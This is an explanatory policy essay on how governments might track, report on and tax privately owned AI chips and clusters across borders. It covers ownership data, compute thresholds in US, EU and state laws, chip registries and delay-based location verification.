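# Government tracking and taxation of privately owned AI compute across borders

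## What AI compute is, who owns it and how it crosses borders

AI compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. The term also refers to the specialised chips that supply it. Private companies own most of it. Every advanced AI system depends on these chips and supply falls short of demand, so governments have begun to ask who holds them and where they go, and some people propose taxing them. Tracking and taxing the chips is hard because a company can keep them in one country, own them through a second and sell their use in a third.

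### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally built for video games), and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

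A single chip is of little use for an advanced model, so companies link thousands of them with fast networking to work on one task. The linked group is called a cluster. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, puts the total power draw of an AI data centre at roughly twice that of its chips, so a cluster of 4,000 chips at 1,000 watts each would need about 8 megawatts.

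AI chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through a model and keeps adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the model, which anyone with the file of finished weights and enough chips can do. Each answer to a user takes little computation, but a popular product gives a great many answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest for inference. Since the same hardware can do either job, a government can't tell from a chip's location which one it is doing.

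The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, as litres measure an amount of water. FLOP/s, operations per second, measure the speed of a chip or a cluster. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose that 4,000 H100s reach 40% of it and run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

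4,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Rules about models generally use a total of this kind, and rules about hardware use speed.

US export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each value. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length prevents a seller from making the chip look weaker by quoting a different precision because, as a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. At 8 bits, the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which also gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. TPP can be added up across a shipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security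 (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, requires licence applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each AI item they want to export. For 4,000 H100s, the total is about 63 million.

Researchers who compare different makes of chip usually convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses rated speed and ignores memory and networking, so it is only a rough guide to a chip's performance in practice.

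### The firms that make the chips

Almost every advanced chip passes through a handful of firms. The main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, and Nvidia's designs account for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. All except Huawei rely on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC combines the processor with high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto the silicon. US controls restricted Huawei from using TSMC. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

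Chips are easier to count when they leave the factory than afterwards. *AI Chip Owners* points out that Nvidia and other vendors often deliver chips to firms that assemble servers, and record the sale at that moment. The vendor's accounts may therefore not show which company eventually installs the chips.

### Who owns them, who uses them and where they stand

The world's total AI compute is known only from estimates, which differ. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total closer to 20 million at the end of 2025.

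Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

The companies that own AI compute are often not the ones that use it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, about 1.2 million. Both rented nearly all of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Rentals can also form chains, as when Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and to Google, the largest owner of AI compute.

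Outside investors or a data-centre developer may share legal ownership of a cluster with the technology company that controls it, through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists to hold one asset). Epoch AI assigns the chips in such clusters to the controlling company, "without strict legal/financial criteria". That is sensible for a study of who has power over AI, but a tax office could not issue bills on that basis.

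Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The method works because almost every advanced chip is packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data by 何 (2026). The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

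Epoch AI has two estimates of China's share of the world's compute. The 5% estimate measures ownership and counts chips that Chinese companies bought openly, while the 10% estimate measures where chips are located. Smuggling may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and adding those would raise the ownership figure to around 8%.

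The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but this count is a less useful measure of AI compute because data centres vary hugely in size and many do no AI work. For example, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Any count also goes out of date quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. The total stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's index of research on the subject. At that rate, a complete register would cover less than 40% of existing computing power after a year without updates.

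### Four ways across a border

Take an invented company, Larkfield, with its headquarters in country A. Larkfield buys 4,000 H100s at $34,000 each, for $136 million.

The simplest way to move compute out of a country is to ship the chips. Larkfield finds cheap electricity in country B and ships all 4,000 chips to a data centre there. Governments have long known how to trace such shipments, which have a customs declaration, a carrier and a declared value, and country A may require an export licence first. These records cover only the first journey, so if someone later trucks the chips from B to another country, A will learn of it only if somebody reports it.

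Compute can also cross a border while the chips stay where they are. Larkfield rents its cluster to Osier, a company in country C, at $2 per chip per hour, or about $70 million over a full year. Osier's engineers work from their own offices and send instructions and data over the internet. Country C has gained the use of 4,000 advanced chips without an import appearing in its customs records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of where the largest clusters are, warns for this reason that location does not necessarily determine who uses a machine. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS responded to a commenter who had pointed out that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS said that it shared the concern and was still considering how to address it.

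The third route is to copy the weights. Before Osier moved in, Larkfield used the cluster for 90 days to train its own model, the run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP worked out above. If the model has 500 billion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is 500 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit line can carry it from B to a business partner in C in about seven minutes. The partner needs far fewer chips to run the model than Larkfield needed to train it. The result of three months' work by 4,000 chips has then crossed the border, and Larkfield still has its own copy.

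In the last case, Larkfield sets up a subsidiary in country D, where taxes are low, and transfers ownership of the chips to it, but the chips stay in country B. Osier now pays its annual $70 million to the subsidiary. The subsidiary pays the data centre in B $15 million a year for space and power, and it writes off the chips over four years, at $34 million a year. This leaves about $21 million of annual profit in D. The four-year write-off is realistic, since Epoch AI found that a leading chip remains in use for the most advanced models for a median of 3.9 years after its release. Country B hosts the chips and its grid powers them, but the only income recorded there is the data centre's fee. None of the rental profit is recorded in country A, where Larkfield's managers work.

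### Three grounds of authority

Several of these countries can claim authority to make rules for the cluster. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) starts from two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there, which gives country B its claim. Under the nationality principle, a state has authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, which gives A a claim over Larkfield and D a claim over the subsidiary, if D chooses to use it. The users' country may also assert a claim, so C can make rules for what Osier rents. These claims overlap, and none automatically cancels another.

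Governance of AI compute usually starts with territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes a model in which states govern AI through the compute in their jurisdiction. Most states host very little. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in just 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had the infrastructure for training.

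Ownership extends the reach of a few states far beyond their borders. Richardson and colleagues identified the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, where they could. US companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among those with a reported AI purpose. Chinese companies ran 5% by value. The researchers call this an initial estimate, and it is imprecise because they could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, public information on China is limited, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024. Still, a government that pays for a national data centre and hires a US company to run it has probably given the US government a claim over the facility.

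Most countries can base a claim only on the customer, since nearly every country has companies that rent computing power but few have chips or large cloud companies. This is also the weakest basis in practice. Richardson and colleagues stress that turning a claim into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Country B can send inspectors or cut off the electricity. Country A can fine Larkfield. Country C can punish Osier for breaking its rules, but it cannot inspect a building in B unless B or Larkfield allows it.

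### Why governments want to know

Security is the oldest and so far the strongest motive. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on large clusters and the most advanced models, citing national security and foreign policy, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule. The second motive is safety. A regulator may want advance notice of any training run large enough to produce a dangerous model, even if a friendly company carries it out at home. The third motive is revenue, since both the chips and the income from them are valuable.

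These aims call for different data. In Larkfield's case, a security official in A wants to know whether the 4,000 chips are still in B and who owns or controls Osier. A safety regulator needs to know that someone carried out a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which model it produced and who now has the weights, but could ignore where the chips are. The tax authority would want the contract with Osier, the number of hours sold, the $15 million fee and the name of the company in D that holds title. A complete list of chip locations would show whether the chips are still in B, but would provide almost none of the other information.

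## Deciding what must be reported and above what size

A government that wants reports on AI compute has to choose what people report, which could be a training run, a cluster, a company's whole stock of chips or the company itself. It also has to set a size below which nobody needs to report anything.

### Runs, clusters, holdings and companies

The developer files the report on a training run, whoever owns the chips and wherever they are. Larkfield would file the same report for its 90-day run if it had rented the cluster instead of buying it. That suits a safety regulator, who is concerned with the model, but the report doesn't cover how the chips are used after the run ends.

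Whoever owns or operates a cluster must report its capacity, whether the machines train models, answer users' questions or stand idle. Deciding where one cluster ends and the next begins is difficult. An earlier U.S. Senate bill used location, defining a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Electricity use is a cruder measure of a site's capacity. The law firm King & Spalding describes a proposal for large data centres to report their electricity and water use to two federal agencies, with new sites filing estimates 180 days before they open. An H100 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so a site that draws 20 megawatts can run at most about 10,000 of them.

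A report on holdings would count every chip a company owns across all its buildings. A tax on chips would need this total, but none of the laws below requires it. Reporting by company is usually based on annual revenue, which already appears in the accounts. Most lawmakers have so far based reporting on the training run, and several have added a revenue test.

### What governments have required

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports on both training runs and computing clusters. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule with the details. Companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster they built or acquired that had a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and a network carrying more than 300 gigabits per second between its machines. The order set a lower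 threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS planned to handle in a separate survey.

Companies were to email the notices every quarter, covering anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about the security of the training process, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies would have 30 days to answer. The order also called for companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

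The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. If Larkfield were American, it would have had to report a large enough training run wherever the chips were. But its subsidiary in country D is a separate foreign company, and the list does not include foreign subsidiaries, so a very large cluster that the subsidiary owned in country B might have gone unreported.

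BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can supply the country's defence. It argued that military equipment would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know who was making them and how reliable they were. BIS had already used the same power for a mandatory survey in January 2024. But Congress had never voted for these reports, so a president could end them without its approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule.

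The European Union has a lower threshold in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider shows otherwise. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Larkfield's run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would qualify. Larkfield could calculate that total when it booked the 90 days, so it would have to notify the Commission before the run finished. The Act rests on the EU's power to set common rules for its single market. It therefore applies to anyone who offers a model there, even if the company and its chips are elsewhere. The notification duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power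 to fine model providers followed a year later.

The Commission's guidelines also use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. That status alone brings lighter duties, mainly documentation. Epoch AI uses the same figure to define a "large-scale" model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the reporting threshold back at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour), according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before,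 it must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The compute threshold only determines which developers must report, and they don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute they used or where.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the draft put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident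 (New York State Senate, 2026).

New York, unlike California, also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more, so it will often have nobody to name. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model changes. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, charge them for its running costs and fine late filers $1,000 a day. Of these laws, this one comes closest to creating a register of owners, but it covers the owners of companies and does not mention chips.

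Illinois followed in 2026 with the same two thresholds and put its emergency management agency in charge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states are using their ordinary power to regulate business within their borders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's summary, concludes that the laws still reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world.

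The federal government has opposed state rules of this kind, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would copy much of their design. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, sets out two higher tiers that combine revenue with spending on AI development over three years. The "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. Congress has been slow with AI bills in general. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

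### The thresholds converted into chips

These numbers are easier to compare as numbers of chips. Take a cluster of 12 million TPP, a size that US export licensing uses as a dividing line. At roughly 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s, which would cost some $26 million at the 2022 price. Their combined 16-bit peak is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the time they need to reach the EU threshold is:

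10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or a little over a year

They would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ line. The table gives the same calculation for Larkfield's cluster and for one that just reaches the 10²⁰ threshold in the abandoned BIS rule.

| H100s | TPP | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 12 million | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 years | 10.5 years |
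| 4,000 (Larkfield) | 63 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 73 days | 2 years |
| 101,000 | 1.6 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 3 days | 29 days |

Under the two American thresholds, a cluster too small to be reported could still complete a reportable training run. A cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold would cost about $3.4 billion in H100s and could finish such a run in a month. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 290 days. Its owner would not have had to report it, so the government would have learned of the cluster only through the developer's report on the run.

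The number of chips needed also depends on precision. At 8 bits, an H100 is about twice as fast, so about 50,000 reach 10²⁰. The proposed rule set no bit length, but BIS did exclude sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that doubles a chip's rated speed and would have cut the number from 50,000 to about 25,000. BIS also followed industry convention by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have doubled the number of chips needed.

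Thresholds for training runs have the same weakness. California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations" of any bit length equally, so if Larkfield trained at 8 bits with the same utilisation, its total would double to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 90 days. A threshold in TPP, which adjusts for bit length, largely avoids the problem.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

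Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Training compute can be estimated earlier, since a developer that has booked chips for a fixed period knows roughly what the total will be. BIS could ask for six months' notice only because developers can make this estimate in advance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists further reasons why compute has served as a stand-in for capability: a model's errors fall predictably as training compute grows, outsiders can detect and measure compute, and governments can deny people access to it because so few firms make the chips.

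A fixed threshold that only the leading models exceed today will soon catch many others. The compute behind the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and at that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in a count from about 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 above that threshold by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring put the number above 10²⁶ FLOP at a handful today and cite projections of about 30 by 2027. Epoch AI expects more than 200 by 2030 and warns that the 10²⁶ threshold could become hard to operate.

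If better algorithms let developers get the same ability from a tenth of the compute, a model that would once have needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold in the American rules. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The usual response to both problems is to revise the threshold. From January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. But the two problems call for opposite revisions, because raising the threshold keeps the caseload small but lets more capable models go unreported, while lowering it does the reverse. Regulators could also use a relative threshold. Epoch AI, for instance,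 calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. But a developer cannot be sure of its model's rank before release, because that depends on what its rivals are training. California's reviewers must consider this problem, since the law tells them to favour definitions that developers can apply to themselves before training begins and that outsiders can verify.

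A revenue test is easier to manage as the number of models grows, since one high-revenue company may train dozens and still be a single entry on the regulator's list. It is worse at catching a new company that has raised billions but sold little. In California, such a company would still have to publish release reports and report incidents, but it would escape the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover it sooner, but only once it had $50 million in revenue.

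Developers can also shift computation from training to inference, when the model is in use. A model can often do better on a hard question if it reasons for longer, or produces many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model working this way may need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach a capability that would take 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. That would put the model below even the EU's systemic-risk line. The paper also compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

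*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights a and b are equal, a developer that cuts training compute tenfold and uses ten times as much inference compute keeps the same score. The paper calls the measure imperfect. Its main drawback for a reporting rule is that inference compute depends on how customers use the model, which can change at any time after release, so the developer would no longer know in advance where it stands relative to the threshold. Cluster reports avoid this problem because owners must file them regardless of how the chips are used.

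Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. According to the National Law Review's summary, an earlier version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models and included a test of $100 million in compute costs. The final text dropped both. Like California's law, it includes the compute used for later changes to an existing model, which covers fine-tuning. But a new small model trained on another model's answers is not obviously a change to an existing one, so its developer could argue that only the compute used to train the small model counts.

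Together, these objections seem to me to rule out a compute threshold as the final test of danger. They are a much weaker case against using it as a first filter to decide which developers a regulator should question, because the largest runs still come from a few companies that can afford the paperwork.

### Runs in several places and holdings below the line

Splitting a training run across several sites does not change its total compute. If Larkfield did half its run in country B and half in another country, the total would still be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Larkfield would still have to notify the Commission. Cluster thresholds are easier to avoid. If a company puts 10,000 H100s in each of eleven cities, each site is at about a tenth of the 10²⁰ threshold, although together they exceed it. The sites can train copies of the same model separately and combine the results from time to time, which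 needs much less bandwidth than running as one machine. This would probably be slower than using a single cluster, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting might accept that.

The answer depends on how the rule adds sites together. The Senate bill's definition covers only physically co-located machines, so it would miss all eleven. The BIS definition required only that machines be "transitively connected", so if A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to one cluster. Distance did not matter, but the links had to carry more than 300 gigabits per second, and a company could deliberately use slower ones. At 300 gigabits per second, a 500-gigabyte file of weights transfers in about 13 seconds. A link a tenth as fast would take a little over two minutes, which is tolerable if the sites exchange results only a few times a day. Adding up everything that a company and its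 affiliates own, as the state laws do with revenue, would close this gap for one owner. It would not catch a developer that rents part of the total from each of several unrelated cloud companies, because none of those companies would have anything to report.

Governments could also set a much lower threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Most of these four would require a regulator to license or monitor activity above one threshold and ban it above a higher one. One proposal would start monitoring clusters at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and another at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The strictest, by Scher, would start at clusters of 16 H100s and training runs of 10²² FLOP. These two thresholds are consistent, since 16 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 18 days to complete such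 a run.

Sixteen H100s cost about $544,000, which many universities and mid-sized companies can afford. By Epoch AI's figures, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents belong to owners other than the five largest. If these were all in groups of 16, a register would need some 360,000 entries. The real number must be far lower, because other large companies hold many of those chips, but keeping the register would still be a different kind of task from questioning 15 companies.

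Whether small holdings matter depends on why the government wants the information. A safety regulator could reasonably ignore a cluster of 760 H100s, because the chips would be obsolete long before they reached 10²⁶ FLOP. But the same cluster is $26 million of hardware, which matters to a tax office or a customs officer looking for smuggled chips. For them, ten owners of that size matter as much as one owner with 7,600 chips, and no threshold on training runs would cover the ten smaller owners.

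All these rules also depend on what companies choose to tell the government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check a reported compute figure or discover an unreported run. Britain, where developers voluntarily submit models for testing, had none either. If Larkfield said its run had lasted 70 days instead of 90, the reported total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. To detect the lie, the Commission would need to know which chips Larkfield had used, where they were and how long they had been running.

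## Finding out where the chips are

To check what a company reports about its chips, a government needs independent evidence. Sale records, signals from the chips, and the buildings that house them can each supply some of it.

### A register of chips

Every AI chip has a serial number, and so few firms make the chips that a government could try to register each one, much as it registers cars. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules. A chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory, though no chip on sale is known to do this. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain, because otherwise a developer could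 use chips that inspectors didn't know about. The saved copies could expose a false claim about the length of a run, such as Larkfield's claim of 70 days instead of 90.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues turned the supply-chain part into a policy proposal in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under which makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers of chips to a registry. A complete register would need an entry whenever a chip changes hands, place or condition:

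| Event | Who files | What the entry holds | How a gap appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Serial number, model, TPP | A foreign designer has no duty to file |
| Sale | Designer, server builder or distributor | Buyer and date | The entry names a server builder, not the final owner |
| Installation | Owner | Address and cluster | The owner gives a false address |
| Resale or transfer | Seller and buyer | New owner and address | A reseller closes down without filing |
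| Scrapping | Owner | Date and proof of destruction | The owner declares a working chip dead |

The United States already collects some information on where chips go. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, and licence applications name the quantities and end users. These records show what was exported but not what a site holds now (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Only foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance, under its Data Center Validated End User scheme, must keep an inventory and report on it twice a year.

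Resale is the biggest obstacle to tracking chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. US export law still binds a foreign reseller, but Nvidia is not liable for what the reseller does unless it knew that the chips were going somewhere forbidden, so it has little legal reason to follow a chip past the first buyer. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

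Scrapping leaves a smaller gap. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, Larkfield would scrap about 18 of its 4,000 chips annually. It could hide a few sales among those, but reporting several hundred scrapped chips would look suspicious.

A register would also let inspectors choose chips at random. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving an owner 24 to 48 hours to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which leaves little time to fetch them back from another country. Suppose that Larkfield has secretly sold 400 of its 4,000 chips and an inspector asks for 20. The chance that Larkfield still has all 20 is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the request exposes the sale 88% of the time. If Larkfield has sold only 40, the same request exposes the sale 18% of the time, and the inspector would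 have to ask for almost 300 chips for a 95% chance of exposing it. No government uses the method yet, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification uses a measurement instead of paperwork. Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that is unique to each chip. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its key. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go there and back:

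maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,000 km away. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, is about 1,900 km from Hainan, in the far south of China, so a chip that answers it within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Radio links are faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, but they would only raise the limit to 1,500 km, which is still short of Hainan. The test is harder to meet in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local landmark within 1.4 milliseconds to give the same assurance.

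A fast reply shows that the chip is close, but a slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, the network is busy, or the owner added a delay on purpose. A regulator can treat a slow reply only as a reason to investigate.

With several landmarks, the chip must be inside the area where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method, which uses past measurements to estimate the chip's most likely position. This can narrow the location further, since internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, but it is easier to fool. Suppose traffic in some region normally covers only 100 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip would then suggest a distance of 500 km, but a chip on a direct private line could be 1,000 km away.

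CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that far and back in a third of a millisecond. The method would therefore struggle to tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Satellite positioning is more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are too easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which the machines in a delivery keep checking that the others are nearby. This would show that the machines were still together, but not where they were.

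Location verification costs little for an industry of this size. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of what Larkfield paid for its chips. Avellar and Grunewald add less than $1 million for developing the firmware. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the think tank where Grunewald works, put the whole cost at under $1 million for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

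The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected. It cannot track a chip during shipping or storage, when a smuggler is likely to divert it, although the chip's failure to appear at its destination would eventually be a clue. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in a few suspicious shipments to cover that stage, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, which cites two people with direct knowledge.

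The result is also only as trustworthy as the key and the landmarks. Someone who extracted a chip's key could have another machine reply in its place, and someone who controlled a landmark could falsify the timing. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests. A longer-term proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is to enclose each chip with a tamper-resistant secure processor that can enforce rules. Chips already in use have no such processor, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a strong version of FlexHEG would make location tracking unnecessary, because governments could rely on the chip to follow the rules wherever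 it was.

### What Nvidia now offers

Researchers have tested a basic version of the delay method on H100s, using rented Google servers as landmarks. Nvidia then built Fleet Intelligence, free software announced in December 2025 that lets data-centre operators monitor the health and location of their GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines data from the servers with communication delays.

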